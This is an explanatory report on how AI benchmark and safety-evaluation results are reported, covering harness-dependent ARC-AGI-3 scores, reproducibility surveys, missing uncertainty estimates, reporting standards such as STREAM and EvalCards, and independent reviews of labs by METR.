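Astra's most widely repeated score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out how to play unfamiliar games. OpenAI's table put it in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. Astra's 99.9% came from OpenAI's harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

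In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness but not that GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from a different one. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. Readers could find it because the ARC Prize Foundation published both results on launch day, with a table of every reasoning level it tested and what the runs cost. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098, so a customer could reasonably care more about the 99.9% score. The foundation now plans to publish results from both harnesses side by side.

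### A table that includes the losses

Companies can also mislead by showing only the benchmarks on which their model wins. xAI avoided this when it launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026. It published a table of ten benchmarks with the best score on each in bold, and rivals had the best score on seven of them, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). The table also gave the benchmarks' version numbers, which matter because Grok 4.6 scored 26% on version 3.0 of the coding test Terminal-Bench and 88.4% on version 2.1.

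xAI left out details of its trials, and the table compares Grok 4.6 at "high" effort with rivals at "max". For the rivals, xAI used the best score it could find in any published source, so the conditions probably differ from one cell to the next. Musk nevertheless wrote on the day of the launch that Grok 4.6 was "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". Any such ranking depends on how much weight each of the three gets, and Musk gave no weights.

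## Surveys of how evaluation results are reported

Surveys give a better idea of how often reports fall short than individual launch charts do. In some surveys, researchers tried to repeat published experiments and looked at what the successful attempts had in common. In others, they counted how many papers, benchmarks or model reports left out basic information.

### Replicating 255 papers without their code

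*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reviews 255 of Edward Raff's own attempts to implement published algorithms from their descriptions alone. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and many of the attempts were for a software library. Raff excluded any paper whose code he discovered before the attempt succeeded.

An attempt counted as a success if Raff's own program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Where a paper compared algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to match. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By these rules, 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

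Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested separately whether each was related to success. Tables, graphs and equations were counted per page so that long papers would not have higher counts just because of their length. The table shows six of the results. A p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if the feature had nothing to do with success. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as how quickly a model learns.

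| Feature | Relationship with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Positive | below 10⁻²⁴ |
| Hyperparameters stated | Positive | 0.000008 |
| Equations per page | Negative | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | Positive | 0.010 |
| Graphs per page | Not significant | 0.139 |
| Authors' code available | Not significant | 0.213 |

Raff scored a paper's readability by how many readings it took to write a complete implementation. The score therefore partly measures how hard the paper was to replicate, which makes the result for readability less impressive.

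Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors while trying to reproduce the results. Raff succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Many of the papers evidently left out information that their authors could supply. Missing information may not explain the whole gap, though, because a reply may also have encouraged Raff to keep trying.

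### Why the result for tables proves little

Raff suspects that tables help because they give a second team exact values to match, which may be harder to read from a graph. This is plausible, since people look up single values more accurately in tables, but the data are weak evidence for it.

With 26 tests at the 5% level, one or two features would appear significant by chance. A standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/26, or about 0.002. The p-values for readability and hyperparameters are well below this threshold, while those for tables and equations are above it. The evidence for a contrast between tables and graphs is weaker still. Their p-values of 0.010 and 0.139 correspond to results 2.6 and 1.5 standard errors from zero, respectively. If both relationships run in the same direction and the two estimates are independent, the difference is only about 0.8 standard errors.

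Raff counted every table, so a table of hyperparameters raised the count as much as a table of results did. Papers with many tables also differ from other papers in ways that could explain why they were easier to replicate. Papers that emphasised theory were harder to replicate than those that emphasised experiments, and experimental papers probably have more tables. Careful authors may both include more tables and describe their methods better.

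Tables could even have affected Raff's verdicts more by making success easier to recognise than by making the algorithms easier to build. Someone with exact published values can quickly confirm that a program comes within 10% of them, while someone with only a small graph may keep looking for a mistake that isn't there, or give up. To separate these explanations, researchers could give several teams the same papers and randomly assign each team to see the results as tables or as graphs.

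### How long replication took

Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, examined how long the same attempts took. Survival analysis comes from medicine and studies the time until an event such as death. Here the event is a successful replication, so a shorter time is better. Raff could work out the time for 90 of the 162 successes from personal records and the history of the library's code. The median was 53.5 days, but a few took years and raised the mean to 218.8 days. No one had recorded the time spent on the 93 failures, so Raff assumed 218.8 days for each and treated the paper as not yet replicated by then.

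The analysis used a Cox model, which has the form

rate at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The rate is how quickly papers not yet replicated at time t become replicated. λ₀(t) is a baseline rate, each x is a feature of the paper, and each β is the effect of that feature. The model estimates all the effects together, so the β for tables measures their effect after adjusting for readability, hyperparameters and the other features.

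In this joint model, the p-values were 0.86 for tables, 0.74 for equations, 0.51 for graphs and 0.49 for hyperparameters. The smaller sample does not explain the result for tables, which were still significant when Raff tested the features one at a time on the same 183 papers. Other features probably account for some of what tables seemed to predict on their own.

The joint model's estimate for tables is too imprecise to show that they are useless, though. The best estimate is that one more table per page multiplies the rate by 0.88, but the standard error given in the paper implies a 95% interval from 0.21 to 3.7, which is compatible with a large harm, a large benefit or no effect. The p-values are also approximate, because Raff had to add a penalty to the model to get an answer from it.

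A second, more flexible model correctly predicted which of two papers Raff would replicate first for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for the simpler model. In the flexible model, papers with at least one graph per page took slightly longer to replicate than papers with fewer. Tables mostly shortened the time, but only within a narrow range of tables per page. Raff recommends distinguishing between types of graph before drawing conclusions. A learning curve and a bar chart of final scores, for example, help a replicator in quite different ways.

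### Shared code and data

Neither of these studies could measure how much shared code helps, because Raff did not use any. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) used whatever the original authors had released. The team selected 30 highly cited experimental papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight required data or hardware that the team could not realistically get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and compared the results of the experiments it completed with the published ones.

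| Authors shared | Papers | All completed experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial matches, the team succeeded with 86% of the papers that came with code and data and 33% of those that came with data only. (The text describes the 33% as "five out of ten", but it is five out of fifteen.) The 95% Wilson intervals are 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. Sharing code very likely helps, since a team that has the code does not need to write it, but the samples are too small to estimate how much.

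The definition of success is also generous. A paper counted as a full success if every completed experiment matched, even if the team completed only one out of ten. In one partial success, one of 68 experiments matched, seven failed and the team never completed the other 60. Many data-only attempts ran out of time, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

The paper's list of individual studies labels only one a full success, but its summary counts six. The percentages in the list support the summary, so the labels are probably wrong. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the percentages of experiments that matched and that failed for each study.

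Raff found no clear sign that authors who release code write papers that are easier to replicate without it. Gundersen and colleagues asked a different question and found that replicators do better when they can use the code, so the two findings need not conflict.

They also differ on hyperparameters. In Raff's first study, reporting hyperparameters had one of the strongest relationships with successful reproduction. Gundersen and colleagues found parameters missing from six studies but still reproduced four of them at least partially. Six cases are too few to contradict Raff's result, and shared code often contains the parameters that a paper leaves out.

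The team recorded 69 problems of 20 types. Of the 69, 24 were ambiguous descriptions of a method, experiment or implementation, but poor documentation of data seemed to do the most harm. In five studies the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the paper didn't explain how the data was split into training and test sets. The team could not reproduce any of these studies, even partly. It also used a statistical model to rank the problems by importance, but the ranking is unreliable because a model with 20 features can fit almost any results from 22 studies.

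Estimates of how much AI research others can replicate differ widely. The rate was 26% in an earlier survey cited by Gundersen and colleagues, which checked 400 papers for documentation without running any experiments. Gundersen and colleagues' own rate was 50%, including partial successes. Counting only the experiments they completed, 6 of the 22 papers (27%) meet Raff's 75% threshold, and another just misses it with 34 matches out of 46 (74%).

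Raff's 63.5% is higher partly because Raff had no time limit (one replication took four and a half years, on and off) and knew many of the methods well. Gundersen and colleagues therefore think the figure is probably too high for machine learning in general. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020), Raff calls it a lower bound, because specialists might have replicated papers that Raff could not. Both could be right, since Gundersen and colleagues are describing the whole field, while Raff is describing what a more expert reader could have done with similar papers.

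Gundersen and colleagues also write that Raff's success rate increased from 63.5% to 84% after contact with authors. The 84% covers only the 26 papers whose authors replied. The rate was 46% for all 50 papers that Raff asked about and 68% for the other 205, presumably because people write to authors when they are stuck.

### How often uncertainty is missing

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of benchmark papers. It covers papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts selected and coded the final 445. Only 16.0% of these, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

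Two experts independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That average covers 30 questions, many of which require more judgment than checking whether a paper contains an error bar, so agreement on whether papers reported uncertainty may well have been higher. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

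*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) found a less severe problem among 24 benchmarks, most of them widely used. At least two of its authors scored each benchmark against 46 criteria and then agreed on a final score. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither run the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty, while the developers of the other 10 (42%) had done at least one of these.

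Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 42% and 16%, because the Wilson interval for 10 out of 24 is 24% to 61%, which excludes 16%. The samples and definitions also differ. *BetterBench* gave credit for repeated runs, even without a statistical test, and looked at websites and code repositories as well as papers. It also included eight benchmarks for systems other than large general-purpose models and favoured well-known benchmarks, whose developers may take more care than most.

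*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 22 studies of fairness in AI hiring systems, taken from an earlier survey of the field, reported their fairness scores. Of 28 sets of results, 21 (75%) gave only point estimates. Of the other seven, four gave some measure of variability for every result, two gave confidence intervals for some results, and one gave an unspecified measure of variability for some results. The sample covers one narrow field and depends on which studies the earlier survey chose, so the 75% is not a rate for AI evaluations in general.

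| Survey | Sample | Share with a measure of uncertainty | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmark papers | 16% | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Wilson and colleagues | 28 sets of hiring-fairness results | 25% | Any measure of variability, for at least some results |
| *BetterBench* | 24 benchmarks | 42% | Uncertainty, significance or repeated runs |

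Readers can usually calculate a missing standard error for a simple accuracy, but this is harder for fairness scores, which often compare two groups. One common measure, disparate impact, divides the lowest selection rate of any group by the highest. To calculate the ratio's uncertainty, a reader needs to know how many people were in each group and how many of them the system selected.

An average ratio can also hide large differences between cases. Wilson and colleagues re-analysed earlier data on a language model that ranked job applications from equally qualified candidates. The disparate impact ratio averaged 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768. By a common rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination, so the average alone suggests mild but consistent discrimination. But the ratios for individual job descriptions ranged from 0.042 to 1.0, and only 55% fell below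 0.8, or 21% below another common threshold, 0.666. Wilson and colleagues also plotted the distribution of ratios. Readers need it to see how much the model's treatment of candidates varied between jobs, because the confidence interval shows only how precisely the average is known.

### How often methods are missing

Benchmark developers often don't provide a way to repeat their own tests. *BetterBench* assessed 24 benchmarks and found that 17 had no easy-to-run script for replicating the published results, and another 4 had scripts for only some of the results.

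*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to check which details accompanied each one. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, the maximum response length or the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, developers gave these settings 0.0% of the time and third parties 16.6% of the time.

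The 96.5% includes every result that lacks even one of the settings. Some settings matter little, as Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss showed, so the figure is not the share of results that no one can repeat. The audit also relies on a shared database, which may lack details that appear in developers' original reports. This may partly explain the 0.0%, which is surprisingly low given that developers sometimes state how long a model reasoned or which scaffold it used. The comparison between developers and third parties is still worrying, but the exact rates are a better guide to the database than to the original documents.

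*Evaluation Cards* also shows that readers can seldom compare one evaluator's result with another's. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a model's score on a given benchmark. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold.

Some of those differences probably reflect undisclosed methods, but chance can also produce them. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points for one small model on AIME'24. With that much variation, two single runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 46% of the time. Scores on large benchmarks vary much less, so the audit's rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many items and runs each score covers.

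### Three model reports on chemical and biological risks

Software can check whether a field is empty, but not whether a description is good enough for an expert to judge the test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) closely read the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored the reporting of each test of dangerous chemical or biological knowledge against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently. All three then discussed the scores and gave the companies a chance to object.

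Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any. The reporting of each individual test met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

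Under the standard, reports of performance should include a representative statistic such as a mean, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory experiments, so their treatment of uncertainty is easiest to compare on that test. The table shows how they handled two details of the test and lists three details that were missing from every test.

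| Information | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test: labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Virology test: scores of human experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any test: an example question | No | No | No |
| Any test: full details of how evaluators drew out the model's best performance | No | No | No |
| Overall: what results would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

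Google DeepMind gave the intervals but left out the human scores, and its two competitors did the reverse, so no company was more open than the others on both counts. A company that left out one of these details could presumably have published it, since at least one competitor did.

Reed and colleagues show how an omitted comparison can change a reader's impression. The Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison suggests a much more capable model than the report's did, though the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

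The choice of test version can also hide progress. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. The test's developer, SecureBio, later recommended a version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and it could not have reported the difference because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But readers who saw only the equal scores would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

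The Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. It gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the test required memorised facts or planning. A company may have good reason not to publish such a question in full, but Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. Uncertainty also matters in such a small test, because the standard error of a single-run score on 33 questions can be almost 9 points.

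Three reports are too few to represent the industry. Reed and colleagues chose them partly for their detail, so the average report at the time was probably worse. The reports also predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. Reporting still has gaps, such as the unstated number of items in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination benchmark.

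### Results that appear only in figures

These surveys counted missing error bars, settings and scripts, but they do not give a rate for results reported only in figures. Gundersen and colleagues come closest, with 2 of their 69 recorded problems involving results presented in a way that made comparison hard. Only one of the two studies was at least partly successful. A chart without printed values would fit this description, but so would a table that combines several experiments, so the two cases don't show how common figure-only results are.

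Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer checked 51 scaling-law papers and found that 34 provided neither scores nor saved models. Anyone who wants to refit the equations in those 34 has at most a plot to work from. Scaling-law papers may be worse than others in this respect, because they usually plot the results of dozens or hundreds of small training runs, while benchmark papers usually print their main scores in a table.

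People who combine published results in other sciences often face the same problem. Turner and colleagues, for example, wanted 230 series of measurements, but found the numbers for only 4% of them in the publications. A reviewer who can't get the rest from the authors must either digitise the graphs or leave the studies out. Leaving them out could bias the combined result if authors who publish their numbers tend to find different effects from those who don't. Digitising avoids that bias, and it rarely changed the conclusions in Turner and colleagues' test.

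The 4% figure should not be applied to AI evaluations, because they usually report a few summary scores instead of long series. The next survey could find the rate for machine learning by adding one question to its coding form about whether the value of each plotted result also appears in the text, a table or a file.

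## Reporting standards, their effect and the limits of disclosure

Usually no rule requires evaluators to report the number of runs or explain what an error bar means. Several groups have recently tried to write such rules, as scoring guides, summary cards and shared file formats. These rules also have to allow for information that developers may have good reason to keep private, such as test questions about biological weapons.

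### What three standards ask for

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has the most demanding requirements for reporting numbers. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A model report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a report gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

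A report earns half a point for its results if it gives a suitable summary statistic, such as the mean score. It earns the full point if it also briefly justifies the choice of statistic and gives the number in the text, in a table or in a graph "with clear text labelling". That phrase presumably means that the values are printed on the graph, so a bar that readers have to measure would earn only half a point. But a lenient grader might accept a labelled axis, so the wording could be more precise.

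A report earns half a point for uncertainty if it gives a standard error, or a confidence interval with its level. Full credit also requires the number of runs. STREAM does not require the report to identify which sources of variation the interval covers, although this can change its width considerably. In STREAM's sample answers, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Dividing 8.2 by √10 gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval of 5.1 points each way, which nearly matches the printed interval. The printed interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs, and not variation from the choice of questions.

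The same sample answers show why readers need the number of runs. Another table in STREAM repeats the mean, the interval and the best run, 68.8%, but gives the number of runs as five. Five can't be right if the standard deviation is 8.2 points, because the best run would then be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and none of five values can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from their mean.

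*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how people report evaluations and presents a short card designed to fix the problems found. The card lists the languages tested and gives the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each capability. Gaps are easy to see in this format. In the example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, the metric column reads "N.A" for 6 of the 11 capability tests.

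The example cards have no columns for the number of items, the number of runs or the uncertainty, and the Qwen card shows why they are needed. It reports a score of 25.0% on AIME 2024, which would be 7.5 of the 30 problems, so the score must be an average over several runs. The 41.7% on GPQA-Diamond must also be an average, because it falls between 82 and 83 correct answers. A developer could add the number of runs in the footnotes, but the card format doesn't require it.

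Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a result, with a form, a responsible team and a timeline for replies. If a challenge is justified, the developer should correct the result or retest the model. Readers who noticed the changing scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement could have used such a procedure to ask for an explanation.

*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, depends less on developers' cooperation. Software gathers results and settings from existing databases and shows readers which fields are empty, without assigning grades. Each score also has a path that identifies the exact test. For example, the path shows that GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis.

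| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | The developer | The developer | Software, from existing records |
| Uncertainty | Required, with the number of runs for full credit | No column | Not considered when flagging scores that differ |
| Individual items | One example question and answer | None | From a shared database, where available |
| Missing information | Costs points, unless a third party vouches for it | "N.A" in the cell | A visible warning |

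### Which rules are binding

Developers can ignore all three standards without penalty. Researchers have less choice when they submit papers to machine-learning conferences, many of which now require them to describe their models, datasets, code and experimental procedures clearly. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019, as perhaps the most successful standard of its kind. But conference requirements don't apply to a company that announces a model in a blog post without submitting a paper.

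Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to undergo evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But a company can be required to run tests without being required to publish the results in a form that readers can check, so it could run every test that Article 55 requires and still show the public only a bar chart.

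Tests of dangerous capabilities are also part of companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose whether to sign. Most of what the public learns about these tests therefore still depends on what companies decide to publish.

### Releasing results for every item

None of the three standards requires item-level results. With these, readers can calculate whatever statistics they need, including ones that the developer did not anticipate. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues published averages and standard deviations for GSM-Symbolic, but their critics wanted to know which templates had caused the declines.

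A shared format makes such files easier to combine. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources, so their software has to match the names before it can compare scores. They take their results from Every Eval Ever, the format and public database by Batzner and colleagues, which can hold both summary scores and item-level results. Converters translate the output of three common evaluation programs into the format, so evaluators who use one of these programs don't have to fill in a form.

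The simplified record below describes model A's single run on GPQA-Diamond. Some of its fields, such as the evaluator's relationship to the developer, come from Every Eval Ever.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, 14 March 2026 |
| Benchmark and number of items | GPQA-Diamond, 198 |
| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | Third party |
| Harness and version | Name, version number |
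| Prompt template | Link to the file |
| Temperature; maximum response length | 0.5; 16,000 tokens |
| Runs | 1 |
| Scoring rule | Letter must match; provider errors count as wrong |
| Score | 0.757576 |
| Standard error | 0.0305, covering items and answers |
| Place in the report | Figure 2, first bar |

A second file has one row per item. These rows show the first three items for models A and B:

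| Item | Cluster | Run | A: status | A: score | B: status | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 01 | 1 | Answered | 1 | Answered | 1 |
| 002 | 02 | 1 | Answered | 1 | Answered | 0 |
| 003 | 02 | 1 | Provider error | 0 | Answered | 1 |

A reader needs only the score and its place in the report to redraw the chart. A's scores in the second file should average to the published score, and Miller's formula applied to them should give the standard error.

 

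Leaving out the rows with provider errors gives the score under the other scoring rule. The cluster column shows which items are related and need Miller's correction.

For a paired comparison, the reader subtracts B's score from A's in each row. Model A's lead of five items is 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is 1.1 points if A got everything right that B did plus five more, and 5.1 points if A got 53 items right that B missed and B got 48 right that A missed.

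None of these calculations requires the text of the questions. An evaluator can replace each question with an arbitrary number, as long as that question has the same number in every model's file.

### Whether standards change practice

Error bars are still not standard, although checklists are widely used. Only 16% of the conference papers in Bean and colleagues' survey used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The share might have been lower without checklists, so the survey can't show that checklists had no effect.

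An evaluator can also truthfully answer "yes" to a checklist question without telling readers much. Scale AI, for example, could have said it reported uncertainty, even though Arawjo could not tell what its plus-or-minus figures meant. A false "yes" is harder to detect because someone has to compare the answer with the paper.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of box-ticking in STREAM by asking for specific facts. A developer might give a vague answer if asked how it built a test, so they ask what qualifications the people who wrote the answer key had and whether anyone checked it independently. Five people used a late draft to score two model reports, and the team then clarified the criteria that had caused problems. Specific questions make evasion more obvious, but readers still can't tell from an answer alone whether it is true.

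In Reuel and colleagues' audit, the median benchmark has information in only 3 of 28 documentation fields (10.7%). This figure is better evidence about the coverage of the audit's software than about developers' documentation, so it doesn't show that documentation standards have failed. The software takes its descriptions of benchmarks from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. The median benchmark therefore has no card, and many of its fields would be empty even if its developers had documented it perfectly.

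Reed and colleagues' scores for three model reports are a better baseline because those reports predate STREAM. Scoring the same companies' current reports against the same criteria would show how much reporting has changed, but not whether STREAM caused the change, since Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

More complete reports don't necessarily make results easier to replicate. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a detailed report may not be enough, because some results depend on private models, scaffolds or tests. Standards may also emphasize the wrong details. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced most of the studies with missing parameters, but none of those whose online dataset differed from the one described in the paper. The samples were small, but they suggest that releasing the exact dataset may help more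 than reporting more settings.

Researchers could measure how a new rule affects completeness and replicability by comparing how complete papers were before and after it took effect, and by trying to replicate a random sample from each period. They could use a conference that had not adopted the rule to estimate how much practice was changing anyway.

### Reasons to withhold information

Some details of a test could help someone build a weapon. STREAM lets developers omit these details without losing credit if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party makes a statement about them. A redacted example can still be useful. STREAM redacts the pathogen and every step of the answer in its sample question, but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile.

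Developers leave out much more than this objection covers. Publishing the number of runs and the width of a confidence interval would not help anyone make a pathogen, yet the reports on o3 and Claude 4 gave no labelled intervals for the virology test.

Evaluators also keep questions private so that developers can't train later models on them. They can still publish the results for each question under an anonymous number, which gives readers enough for most calculations. To keep the questions private, they must also withhold responses that repeat them. But readers need the wording to find flaws such as the ambiguous clauses in GSM-Symbolic's NoOp variant. An evaluator could release the questions once it has replaced the test.

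Commercial secrecy is a third reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. Secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold training details, but not to withhold the exact height of a bar in a published chart, because competitors can already measure it.

Reporting also takes time, and many teams write model reports under pressure to release the model. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to ask for much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. Many of their sample answers are only a few sentences long. Exporting item-level results takes even less writing, because the evaluation software has already recorded them.

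### Independent reviewers

When evidence has to stay private, a company can let an independent reviewer examine it and publish a judgment. Under STREAM, such reviewers check individual details. Anthropic has gone further by giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should not, for example, own shares in the company.

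These arrangements are still largely voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that they fell short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

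Companies usually keep some control over what reviewers publish. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could redact any non-public information about themselves or withdraw at any time. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective decision.

A document without marked redactions can leave out as much as a redacted one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence about automated research, including internal tests and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report, and METR did not assess whether leaving out the evidence was appropriate.

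METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is good evidence that it is independent, though not that its judgements are correct. METR (2026) reviewed the same report in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

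In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Outside scientists may have to trust that reviewers aren't lying, but they should be able to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. They can also use published evidence to tell which reviewers are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra admits that METR does not fully meet this standard. Its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not the team's prompts or code.

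### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The limits of disclosure are clear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

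The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Readers can examine only part of METR's reasoning, because METR relied partly on evidence that it could not publish. In its main analysis, an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader therefore can't rule out from the index alone that progress had barely accelerated.

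Readers have less evidence for checking other conclusions. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but called the estimate subjective, and some of the evidence behind it is hidden. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have little means of testing METR's conclusion.

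The review still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone could support the view that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. Adding the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models makes that view much harder to defend.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not see how close that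 estimate was to the threshold of 2.

An independent reviewer can therefore catch a misleading summary and report that hidden evidence exists, but readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgment about that evidence. METR acknowledged this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

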